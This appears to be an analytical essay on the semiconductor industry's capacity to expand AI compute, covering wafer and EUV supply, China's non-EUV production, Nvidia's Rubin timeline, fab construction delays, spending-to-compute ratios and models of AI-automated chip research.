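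TSMC shipped 15 million wafers in 2025. If its shipments grew by 7 percent a year, roughly its historical rate of capacity growth, its total from 2026 onwards would reach a billion in 2050. If they grew by 16 percent a year, as they did in 2025, the total would reach a billion in 2041. Most of those wafers would not be for AI, so this is not a forecast of AI supply, but "nearly impossible" now seems too strong.

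Events since 2023 mostly support Shulman's account of how the shortage began. That year, TSMC told investors that AI chips made up 6 percent of its revenue and would reach the teens within five years, a forecast Shulman correctly thought was too low. Once demand became clear, TSMC and ASML both sped up their expansion. ASML can make almost 50 percent more standard EUV machines in 2026 than it sold in 2025, though it may already have had some spare capacity in 2025. TSMC brought forward the start of production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027.

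The shortage persists because capacity is hard to add quickly, although the industry's earlier caution explains why it had so little when the AI boom began. Customers are now asking to order machines for 2030, and ASML still can't supply all they want for 2027. Zeiss needed four years to open the first building of an expansion it began before the boom. The caution may also return. Asian chip shares fell sharply in October 2026 as investors worried about data-centre financing and calls to slow AI development.

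### China's expansion without EUV

China can multiply its spending on chipmaking but can't buy one essential input, EUV machines. ASML has never delivered one to China because the Dutch government has withheld the export licence. China has money for almost everything else. The third phase of its national chip fund, established in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), a very large public investment, though TSMC alone will spend more in 2026.

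Chinese chipmakers have spent heavily on the older machines they are allowed to buy. China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 41 percent in 2024 and was still 33 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML expected its Chinese revenue to drop significantly in 2026. Heise online reports that ASML attributes the earlier peak partly to a backlog of orders from years when it had "underserved" the country. Chinese companies are also making gradual progress with their own lithography machines.

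Manufacturers can print fine patterns without EUV by using the older machines to expose the same layer several times with slightly shifted masks. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect. If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, and 40 percent of the chips work instead of 80 percent, that layer takes eight times as much machine time per working chip. This reduces physical output per unit of input, unlike the price rises elsewhere in the industry.

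Huawei designs China's leading AI processors, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes them. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. That improvement alone would have roughly doubled the number of working chips per wafer. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he had a motive to give a low figure because he was defending the controls. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, but a plan is weaker evidence than a production count.

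China has made advanced chips without EUV, which rules out fixed proportions (σ = 0). Its experience also suggests that σ is well below 1 at the most advanced nodes, where each further shrink requires more exposures and lowers the yield again. But this evidence can't give a precise value, because Chinese firms lack more than EUV. American rules also restrict sales to China of advanced etching and deposition machines. Chinese firms have less production experience than TSMC too, so some of their low yield would disappear with practice even without EUV.

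## Delays from design to fabrication and shipping

Money spent on chips takes months or years to turn into computing power, even when nothing is in short supply. After engineers finish a design, a year or more passes before customers run software on the chips. A new fab usually takes two to four years to build, and EUV lithography took more than thirty to develop. These delays don't change long-run returns to scale, but they can distort estimates of those returns. They also limit how fast an industry can grow by reinvesting its own output.

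### Nvidia's Rubin, from plan to data centre

In mid-2024, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that the company would upgrade its AI chips every year and was developing a platform called Rubin for 2026 (Fortune, 2024). In August 2025, he said that Nvidia had taped out six new chips for Rubin (Wccftech, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Confirms Rubin, the Firm’s ‘Most Advanced’ AI Architecture*). Design therefore took at least 14 months, and probably much longer, because work had begun before the 2024 announcement. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites two to three years as the typical development time for a next-generation chip.

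TSMC then had to make the masks and process the first wafers. Nvidia did not announce when the masks were ready, but its chief financial officer said in August 2025 that the chips were already "in fab" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*), so TSMC must have made at least the masks for the first layers by then. All six chips were back from the manufacturers by 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong*, 2026), about four and a half months after the tape-out announcement. Wafer processing probably took most of that time, since it takes 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips (Yinug, *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*).

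Nvidia sent its first Vera Rubin samples to customers in the last week of February 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, described a schedule in which TSMC would start trial production in October 2025, before customers had samples to evaluate, and Nvidia would complete the final design by March 2026. By May TSMC was mass-producing the chips, and server makers planned to start their own trial production in June, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin to Begin Trial Production in June* (2026).

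Wallstreetcn expected the first Rubin deliveries in July, but NVIDIA (2026) said at the end of May that production shipments would begin in the autumn. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The largest cloud companies had them running in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation, Grace Blackwell (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Rubin took roughly 14 months to go from tape-out to working data centres.

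| Stage | Time | Can it overlap with other stages? | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | At least 14 months for Rubin; typically 2 to 3 years | Yes, with production of earlier chips | Releases now come yearly |
| Tape-out, masks and first chips | About 4.5 months | Partly, with software and server design | Unclear |
| Tests and trial production | About 4 months, from first chips to mass production | Yes, with final design changes | Unclear |
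| Processing a production wafer | 14 to 20 weeks | Not for the same wafer | Longer |
| Packaging and testing | Up to 6 weeks | Not for the same chip | Unclear |
| Server assembly | Under 5 months, from trial production to volume shipments | Partly, because other parts can be ready first | Unclear |
| Installation | About 1 month | Partly, because owners prepare buildings and power first | Halved in one generation |

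The packaging figure is also Yinug's. Wafer processing and packaging together can take 26 weeks, even when the design is complete and the fab has room. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives a similar range, from 12 weeks on average to more than six months.

Wafer processing is getting slower. SemiAnalysis estimated that it takes about three months for TSMC's 5-nanometre process and much longer for 3-nanometre, which Rubin uses, because each new node adds steps. *From Latency to Reaction*, an analysis by the chip-equipment industry association SEMI, finds that average processing time has grown by 14.8 percent a year since 2020, a rate at which it doubles in five years.

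A longer processing time delays chips without necessarily reducing the number a fab finishes each month. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and takes three months to process each one holds 150,000 unfinished wafers. If each wafer takes four months, the fab holds 200,000. It loses one month's output during the change, then returns to finishing 50,000 a month. Monthly output falls permanently only if the extra steps also need time on machines that are already busy, which is SEMI's concern.

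### What yearly releases change

Nvidia now releases chips yearly but still takes more than a year to develop each one. Rubin took about 28 months from Huang's announcement to volume shipments. A company that launches a chip every 12 months and spends 28 months on each has two or three in progress at any time. It releases chips more often by running more projects in parallel, which takes more engineers.

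Nvidia still introduces an entirely new architecture only every two years. Hopper, the architecture of the H100, came in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, and Nvidia plans Feynman for 2028. Under the yearly schedule, improved versions come in the years between, such as Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin Ultra in 2027.

The extra releases still help because finished improvements spend less time waiting for a product. If improvements arrive evenly over time, moving from a release every two years to one every year cuts the average wait from twelve months to six. AI chips have recently gained about 40 percent a year in performance per dollar. Six months of growth at that rate is a factor of e^0.2, so yearly releases make performance per dollar for the chips on sale about 22 percent higher than it would otherwise be. The gain happens once and does not raise the later growth rate. It is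 also smaller for any improvement that has to wait for a new architecture.

### How long a fab takes

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. The table converts the brief's regional averages to months and adds estimates that a fab builder gave to Semiconductor Digest.

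| Region | CSET, 1990–2020 | CSET, 2010–2020 | Fab builder's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Europe (with the Middle East in the CSET data) | 23 | – | 34 |
| China | 23 | 22 | – |
| United States (all the Americas in the first column) | 24 | 30 | 38 |

The fab builder's American figure includes design and permits, which VerWey leaves out. In the United States, a proposed plant must pass state, local and federal reviews before construction begins, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Because these reviews come before construction, they can't explain why construction itself slowed from 22 months in the 1990s to 30 in the 2010s. VerWey suggests that regulation also slows the work once it has begun. Companies built 22 fabs on new sites in the United States in the 2010s, compared with 55 in the 1990s, so builders there also had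 less practice.

Recent projects have mostly taken longer than these averages. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* describes the plant's first wafer of Blackwell chips, produced in October 2025. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months from the start of construction in April 2022, though it uses older and simpler processes. In Dresden, TSMC and its European partners broke ground in August 2024 and planned to start production by the end of 2027, about 40 months later.

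Even in Taiwan, a fab for a new process can take three years. TSMC has broken ground on one for its 1.4-nanometre generation and aims for mass production in the second half of 2028, according to SemiWiki's *TSMC’s 2024 Sustainability Report*. TSMC is still developing the process, so construction may not determine that date.

Larger fabs don't seem to take longer to build. Chinese fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month took an average of 655 days, slightly less than Chinese fabs of all sizes. Large fabs in Taiwan were slower, at 731 days, but there were only four. A company can therefore add a lot of capacity in one project without waiting much longer. VerWey's data exclude extensions of existing plants, which may be quicker because the owner already has land, utilities and trained staff. Packaging plants can be quicker still. According to SemiWiki, TSMC doubled its CoWoS capacity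 to 75,000 wafers a month six months ahead of schedule. Zuhair reports in *TSMC is Reportedly Overwhelmed by Advanced Packaging Demand* that the company has brought some packaging schedules forward by as much as a year.

### Filling the building with machines

A large fab can contain 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections to power, gases, water and other systems, according to Semiconductor Digest. An EUV machine arrives in 40 freight containers, which fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Intel received the first of ASML's High-NA machines in December 2023 and finished assembling it in April 2024, but had not yet calibrated it or used it to make any product.

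Customers wait longer for an ASML machine than the company takes to assemble it. Some want to place orders for 2029 and 2030 because of the shortage as well as the time ASML needs to build a machine.

The total delay depends heavily on whether suppliers expand one after another or all at once. Suppose a lens maker needs four years to expand, and a toolmaker and a chipmaker need two years each. If each waits to start until it has a firm order from its customer, and the lens maker gets its order last, the expansion takes eight years. If all three start together, the buildings are ready in four years, and the only remaining delay is the time to make and install the first machines.

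Huang described this chain of decisions in April 2026, saying, "If I can convince TSMC, ASML will be convinced" (24/7 Wall St., *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Says Manufacturing Bottlenecks Are a '2–3 Year Problem.'*, 2026). Nvidia has an interest in making its suppliers' limits sound temporary, but his estimate of two to three years for manufacturing bottlenecks is about how long a new fab takes. That estimate is optimistic for anything that needs a new building at Zeiss, where the latest one took four years. According to Kerravala, Nvidia now signs supply agreements that extend to the end of the decade. These agreements give its suppliers a reason to start early.

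### New nodes and new lithography

Manufacturing research takes longer to reach customers than chip design does. TSMC began developing its 2-nanometre process in 2019 and started volume production in 2025. About a year before volume production, a manufacturer usually begins "risk production", in which it makes customers' chips using a process it has not yet fully proven. Yinug estimates that once a fab starts making a particular chip, raising yield and volume takes about another 24 weeks.

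AI processors often move to a new node late. TSMC's 3-nanometre family has brought in revenue since 2023, at first mainly from chips for smartphones and personal computers, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Nvidia's first AI processors on it, the Rubin chips, reached customers in 2026. Waiting makes sense for a company that sells very large chips, because defects ruin a much greater share of them while a process is new. If AI processors also arrive three years after the 2-nanometre process does, research that TSMC began in 2019 will reach AI data centres in 2028, nine years later. An improvement in chip design can reach them in two or three years.

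EUV lithography took far longer to reach production than any process node. In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first images made with the technique. ASML started its own programme in 1997 and shipped prototypes to research centres in 2006. Chipmakers first used EUV in volume production in 2018 and 2019. Engineers spent much of the final decade making the light source bright enough to expose wafers at a commercial speed. Although High-NA lithography extends existing EUV technology, Intel will need three to five years from its first delivery of the equipment to production if it meets its target of 2027 or 2028.

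No single lag applies to all chip research, so these figures matter when deciding which research to credit for an improvement. Part of the gain in chips made in 2019 came from work that began in the 1980s, while part of the gain in Rubin came from design decisions made in 2024.

### What delays do to measured returns

A constant delay has no effect on estimates of the research return, r, while everything grows steadily. Suppose research affects chips only after L years, so that

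Q(t) = k × R(t − L)^r,

where Q is performance, R is research and k is a constant. If research grows at a steady rate n, research L years ago was e^(−nL) times what it is now. Substituting this gives

Q(t) = k × e^(−rnL) × R(t)^r.

The delay multiplies performance by the same factor, e^(−rnL), in every year, so performance still grows at the rate rn, and dividing that rate by n still gives r. With r at 5, n at 6.8 percent and a five-year delay, chips have only 18 percent of the performance they would have if research took effect at once, but they improve just as fast. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 5 comes from 43 years of fairly steady growth, so it is not very sensitive to delays.

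Delays matter more when the growth rate of research changes. Suppose r is 5, the delay is five years, and research growth rises from 4 percent a year to 8 percent. For the next five years, chips keep improving by 20 percent a year because they still reflect the older research. After that, they improve by 40 percent a year.

| Years of data since research sped up | Average growth of performance | Growth of research | Estimated r |
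|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 30% | 8% | 3.8 |
| 20 | 35% | 8% | 4.4 |

An economist with only the first five years of data would estimate half the true value. The early estimates would be even lower if chips also responded gradually once research took effect, as they do in the law of motion. If research growth slowed, the estimate would instead be too high. For example, if it fell from 8 percent a year to 4 percent, chips would still improve by 40 percent a year for five years, and the estimate would be 10.

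A similar effect may have raised Davidson's estimate of r to 5.2, which divides 28 percent growth in price-performance by 5.4 percent growth in accumulated research. Growth in accumulated research had been slowing. If it was 6 percent a year when engineers did the work behind those chips, r would be 4.7. This correction is smaller than the differences that come from choosing which GPUs to include.

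Estimates from the current boom are much less reliable. Some of TSMC's 2026 spending on plant and equipment is going into fabs that will not ship wafers before 2028, so comparing 2026 spending with 2026 output would make it seem that extra capital adds little output.

A shrinking delay biases the estimate of r upwards. Suppose performance grows by 35 percent a year and companies cut the delay by one year over five years. Customers then see six years of progress in five, or 42 percent a year. If research grows by 6.8 percent a year, the estimated r rises from 5.1 to 6.2, and falls back once the delay stops shrinking.

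### What delays do to reinvested growth

Delays have a lasting effect on growth when an industry uses its own output to expand, as when computers help to design computers or factories produce equipment for more factories. Let Y be yearly output, and suppose the industry reinvests it. Each unit of reinvested output adds a units to yearly output after a delay of τ (tau) years. Output then grows according to

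dY/dt = a × Y(t − τ).

If output grows at a constant rate g, Y(t − τ) equals Y(t) × e^(−gτ). Dividing both sides by Y(t) gives

g = a × e^(−gτ).

Without a delay, g equals a. A delay puts g on both sides of the equation, so it has to be found numerically. The table gives g for two values of a, using continuously compounded rates.

| Delay | Growth if a = 1 per year | Doubling time | Growth if a = 10 per year | Doubling time |
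|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8 months | 1,000% | 0.8 months |
| 3 months | 82% | 10 months | 383% | 2.2 months |
| 2 years | 43% | 20 months | 110% | 7.5 months |
| 5 years | 27% | 31 months | 57% | 15 months |

Growth slows because output keeps rising while new capacity is under construction. At 43 percent a year, output rises 2.35-fold in two years, so an investment that would have added 100 percent a year to the old level of output adds only 43 percent a year to the new one.

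With a two-year delay, output can still double more often than once every two years, because many projects are under way at once and some of them finish every month. If a is 10, output doubles every seven and a half months. But raising a speeds up growth less when the delay is longer. Going from 1 to 10 makes growth 4.7 times as fast with a three-month delay and only 2.6 times as fast with a two-year delay. If fabs take two years to build, the delay therefore removes much of the benefit of better fabs.

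The three-month and two-year cases roughly match two of the lags that Forethought gives for AI. It estimates that training a new leading AI model takes about three months, putting new chip technology into existing factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building fabs takes years. Forethought adds that these lags might shorten as AI improves the technology.

When an industry can reinvest in both a fast and a slow process, the fast one contributes more to growth than its share of the investment suggests. Suppose each has an a of 0.5, with delays of three months and two years. Then

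g = 0.5 × e^(−0.25g) + 0.5 × e^(−2g),

and g is about 59 percent. The fast process supplies 43 of those percentage points and the slow one 16, although without delays they would contribute equally.

The formula assumes that a stays constant. With increasing returns, a rises as output grows, and growth speeds up. In some models of this kind, output becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, if yearly output starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own size, so that dY/dt = Y², it becomes infinite after one year. Any fixed delay, however short, rules this out, because growth over the next τ years depends only on output that already exists, which is finite. Output can still rise extremely fast, but each round of growth can begin only once the investments from the previous round are in use.

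## Total computing output against total spending

Total compute output equals spending on chips multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. If spending grows at a rate s and computing per dollar at a rate p, output grows at s + p. Each doubling of spending then comes with

(s + p) ÷ s = 1 + p/s

doublings of output. This ratio is easy to calculate for a whole industry but hard to interpret, because it falls when spending speeds up, even if production works exactly as before. With p at 28 percent a year, the ratio is 8 if spending grows by 4 percent a year and 1.28 if it grows by 100 percent.

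### The industry since 2001

The table uses figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association's yearly account of the industry (SIA 2025). The 2001 values for research and capital spending are calculated backwards from the growth rates.

| Series | 2001 | 2024 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | $139.0 billion | $630.5 billion | 6.8% |
| Sales of American chip firms | $71.1 billion | $318.2 billion | 6.7% |
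| American firms' research and development | $13 billion | $70.0 billion | 7.5% |
| American firms' capital spending | $15 billion | $49.5 billion | 5.2% |
| American firms' research and capital spending per employee | Over $100,000 | $235,007 | 3.5% |

American firms' combined research and capital spending grew by 6.4 percent a year, and their spending per employee grew by 3.5 percent. The number of employees therefore grew by about 2.8 percent a year and nearly doubled over the period. American consumer prices rose by about 77 percent. After adjusting for that inflation, world sales rose 2.6-fold, or 1.4 doublings, and American firms' research and capital spending rose 2.4-fold, or 1.2 doublings.

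GPU prices allow a rough conversion from sales to compute output. Epoch AI found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that rate held for all 23 years, and computing stayed a constant share of what buyers paid for, compute output doubled 10.6 times, rising about 1,500-fold. It would then have doubled 7.8 times for each doubling of real sales, and 8.6 times for each doubling of American firms' real research and capital spending.

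The second figure is probably too high, because American firms increasingly paid foreign foundries to make their chips, and the SIA's count excludes the foundries' capital spending. Both figures also depend on the GPU trend. Logic chips and microprocessors made up 43 percent of world sales in 2024, and the rest were memory, sensors and other parts that do little or no arithmetic. If output per dollar had grown only as fast as transistors per dollar of wafer have recently, at 12 to 16 percent a year, the ratio to real sales would be 4 to 5.

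Older data give a lower ratio. In Jovanovic and Rousseau's data on computers from 1960 to 1999, output grew by 39 percent a year while prices fell by 24 percent, so spending grew by about 15 percent. Output therefore doubled 2.6 times for each doubling of spending. Computing got cheaper at a similar pace in both periods, and the ratio was lower before 1999 mainly because spending grew faster.

These long-run ratios combine the effects of extra factories, better designs, production experience and progress in other fields. Since real sales grew by only about 4 percent a year after 2001, nearly all the growth in output came from cheaper computing. The ratios count all of this growth as a result of spending, including any improvement that would have come without higher spending.

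### AI chips from 2023 to 2025

The data on AI chips are much better, because Epoch AI estimates quarterly unit sales and prices for 24 chips. Multiplying each chip's peak performance per dollar by the spending on it gives the compute sold.

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar (early 2023 = 1) | Compute sold (early 2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2023 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
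| Second, 2023 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Second, 2024 | 26.9 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Fourth, 2024 | 38.5 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Second, 2025 | 42.9 | 2.1 | 24 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 60.1 | 2.5 | 40 |

From the first quarter to the last, spending rose 16-fold (4.0 doublings) and compute rose 40-fold (5.3 doublings), so each doubling of spending came with about 1.3 doublings of compute.

Using only the first and last quarters makes the result sensitive to both. In a trend fitted to all twelve quarters, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent). In the same kind of fit, spending grew 2.4-fold a year, which gives a ratio of about 1.45. A different set of data gives a similar ratio of 1.44. Epoch AI found that the cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months and their performance every nine months.

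The uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of about two. Errors in the sales estimates affect the ratio by less, because a miscount of units changes spending and compute by the same proportion. If buyers bought 20 percent more of every chip in late 2025 than Epoch AI estimates, the ratio would fall only from 1.34 to 1.32.

The choice of number format matters more. Nvidia's GB300 costs more than its predecessor, the GB200, but it is 32 percent better value in the price-performance data because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster. In Epoch AI's separate count of chip production, which uses 8-bit arithmetic, the two chips have the same performance, so the GB300 is worse value. Counting the GB300 that way reduces the growth in compute from 40-fold to about 33-fold and the ratio to 1.26.

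Peak arithmetic also leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a new index that includes both. By this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A ratio based on peak arithmetic is therefore too low for that kind of work.

### The 2026 figures

Epoch AI finds that growth in the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from roughly 6-fold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

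Nvidia's accounts can be used to update the ratio. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, or 2.1 times its quarterly average for fiscal 2026. The middle of that fiscal year was about 13 months earlier, so spending on Nvidia's products roughly doubled in a year. If compute sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the ratio was again about 1.3. This estimate is crude because it combines one company's revenue, which includes networking equipment, with the whole market's compute.

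Recent growth in the total compute of Google's chips came mostly from shipping more of them. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped about 65 percent more units in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total compute of the chips shipped doubled. Measured in logarithms, the increase in units accounts for 72 percent of that doubling and better chips account for the rest.

Across the whole chip industry, spending has risen far faster than production. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which compiles the industry's sales figures, expects sales of $1.8 trillion in 2026, up 127 percent, according to IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026). Physical quantities grew much more slowly:

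- The area of silicon wafers shipped was 7.4 percent higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Worldwide silicon wafer shipments increase 7.4% in Q2 2026* (2026).
- In the third quarter it was 13.4 percent higher, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026).
- Sales of wafer-fab equipment will rise by 23 percent in 2026, to $143.9 billion, according to a forecast by SEMI (2026).

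Memory accounts for most of the gap. WSTS expects memory revenue to rise 4.4-fold, to $1.02 trillion, while revenue from logic chips rises by 55 percent. EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reports that WSTS raised its forecast mainly because of demand for memory in AI infrastructure. If memory output grows by the 20 percent that Micron forecast for DRAM, the price per bit will rise 3.7-fold, and each doubling of spending will bring only 0.12 doublings of output. That ratio is low because of higher prices, not a fall in physical returns.

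Buyers of AI processors multiplied their spending 16-fold in less than three years, and at the end of 2025 a dollar still bought more computing than it had at the start of that period. This is good evidence that the supply of AI chips could expand quickly. Rising memory prices could weaken the result in 2026, because every AI processor needs memory.

### What pushes the 1.3 up or down

The 1.3 describes what happened to spending and compute in one period. It would equal a return to scale only if spending rose at the same rate as the industry's inputs and those inputs caused all the growth in compute. Neither condition holds, and the resulting errors bias the figure both upward and downward.

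The largest error comes from progress that was already under way. The chips sold in 2025 use manufacturing processes and designs that engineers began developing before the boom, so performance per dollar would have risen even if spending had stayed flat. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, it would have doubled 1.1 times over the period; it actually doubled 1.34 times. Subtracting this trend lowers the ratio from 1.34 to 1.06. Subtracting Epoch AI's faster trend for GPUs used in machine learning, one doubling every 2.07 years, lowers it to 1.00. So within three years, doubling spending seems to have done little more than double the number of chips of a given quality. However, subtracting the trend also removes the results of earlier research, which a long-run estimate should include.

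AI chips also took factory capacity from other products. The industry as a whole can't expand that way, so the ratio is too high as a guide to it. Spending on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to $196 billion. Total chip sales rose by only about 50 percent before adjusting for inflation, to the $791.7 billion reported in SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026). AI chips' share of the value of world chip sales rose from about 7 percent to about 25 percent.

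Changes in Nvidia's profit margin can bias the ratio either way. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that a B200 costs around $6,000 to produce, and Epoch AI's production data list a price of $37,000, so most of the price doesn't pay for manufacturing. A constant markup wouldn't affect the ratio, because it would multiply spending by the same factor in every quarter. But if the average markup rose by half between early 2023 and late 2025, spending on production rose only 10.6-fold, and the ratio should be about 1.6. If the markup fell, the ratio should be below 1.3.

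Measured performance per dollar also rises when existing chips get cheaper. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a dollar bought 25 percent more H100 performance in 2025 than in 2023.

Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Epoch AI prices their chips at what the companies pay their suppliers. This makes them look cheap beside Nvidia's, so a change in their share of sales could alter the ratio. It made little difference, since the ratio is 1.36 for the Nvidia chips alone, counting those listed separately in both quarters' data.

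The ratio of computing output to spending depends on which dates are compared, because new generations of chips change it. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, while H100s made up most purchases, and then rose rapidly as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced them.

| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in compute | Doublings of compute per doubling of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2023 to second quarter 2024 | 7.1-fold | 7.6-fold | 1.03 |
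| Second quarter 2024 to fourth quarter 2025 | 2.2-fold | 5.3-fold | 2.1 |
| Second quarter 2023 to second quarter 2025 | 5.6-fold | 12.7-fold | 1.5 |

The last row compares two quarters at similar points in their product cycles, when the newest generation had just grown to about 60 percent of spending. By this measure, 1.3 is slightly too low. Product-cycle timing also affects the 2026 data. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July, so Epoch AI suggests that signs of a further slowdown may reflect a lull between generations.

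The ratio understates the long-run response because part of what buyers paid in 2025 will fund research and factories that produce nothing until 2028 or later. There is also a shorter delay between buying a chip and running it, but this has little effect on the ratio if the delay is steady. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 but were running only about 16 million, assuming installation takes three months.

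### What a proper estimate would need

A proper estimate would separate the effect of more production from the effect of more research. In terms of growth rates,

growth of compute = b × growth of physical inputs + r × growth of past research + other progress.

The AI-chip data supply only one equation for at least three unknowns. Compute sold grew by 134 percent a year, compounded continuously, and spending by 101 percent. Suppose that physical inputs grew as fast as spending, that research grew by 6.8 percent a year, as it did between 1971 and 2014, and that there was no other progress. Then the returns to research, r, are 5.0 if the returns to production, b, are 1, but 6.5 if b is 0.9 and 3.5 if b is 1.1. A small error in b causes a large error in r because physical inputs grew so much faster than research. The result for b = 1 matches the headline estimate of 5 by coincidence, since research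 has probably grown faster than 6.8 percent a year recently.

Better data on inputs would help most. Economists would need the hours that each type of machine ran, the wafers each fab started at each process node, and the number of engineers in production and in research. They would also need price indexes for machines and materials, to separate extra equipment from more expensive equipment. The output data would have to cover all chips, including phone and laptop processors, so that capacity moving to AI wouldn't be counted as growth. Epoch AI has begun estimating the share of the world's advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory and packaging capacity that goes to the four largest designers of AI chips in its data, but its estimates start only in 2024.

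Even perfect records would not be enough if everything grew steadily, so the inputs also have to change for reasons unrelated to technical progress. The jump in demand for AI chips after 2022 is a promising case because it came mostly from advances in AI software. Economists could estimate b by following one process node through the boom, which holds the technology fixed, and comparing its machine-hours and engineers with its output of working chips. To estimate r, they would need to compare technologies whose research budgets grew at different rates, with perhaps a decade of data after the budgets diverged.

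## What changes if AI supplies the labour

People still do most of the research behind better chips, and faster chips do not directly create more researchers. If AI could do that research, as in Shulman's argument, computing power would be an input to chip research as well as its output. If the research return, r, were also above 1, each doubling of performance could come sooner than the last.

In an example from Forethought, a system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. If doubling the inputs only doubles output, 400 units produce 40, the system reinvests 4, and growth stays at 1 percent. If doubling the inputs quadruples output, 400 units produce 80, the system reinvests 8, and growth rises to 2 percent, then to 4 percent after the next doubling.

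Human population growth accelerated for a long time. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and found better ways to farm. The acceleration ended when people in richer societies began to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could restart it, because an economy can turn extra output directly into more AI workers.

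For chips, suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the performance of each chip, Q. Putting Q in place of research input in the law of motion gives

growth rate of Q = c × Q^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two years, as under Moore's law.

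| | r | Second doubling | Fourth | Seventh | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 0.2 | 5 | 1.1 years | 0.4 years | 0.1 years | 4.6 years |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.08 | 5 | 1.6 years | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 7.9 years |
| λ = 1, β = 0.53 | 1.9 | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.3 years | 6.4 years |
| λ = 1, β = 1.25 | 0.8 | 2.4 years | 3.4 years | 5.7 years | 25 years |

So r determines whether progress accelerates, and the gap between λ and β determines how quickly. An industry with an r of 1.9 and no duplicated work completes seven doublings sooner than one with an r of 5 whose researchers often repeat each other's work. The table stops at seven doublings because they would use up most of the 200-fold improvement that may remain for current chip technology.

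### From 5 to 4 in chip technology

Forethought distinguishes two ways AI could expand computing power. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build the chips and factories.

For chip technology, Forethought starts with Davidson's r of about 5 and adjusts it three times. AI would supply only the labour in research, and Forethought assumes labour is 60 percent of the inputs, so r falls to 3. Better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, which might double r to 6. Later improvements will be harder to find, which might reduce r to 4. Forethought estimates a roughly 65 percent chance that this loop alone would produce accelerating progress, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

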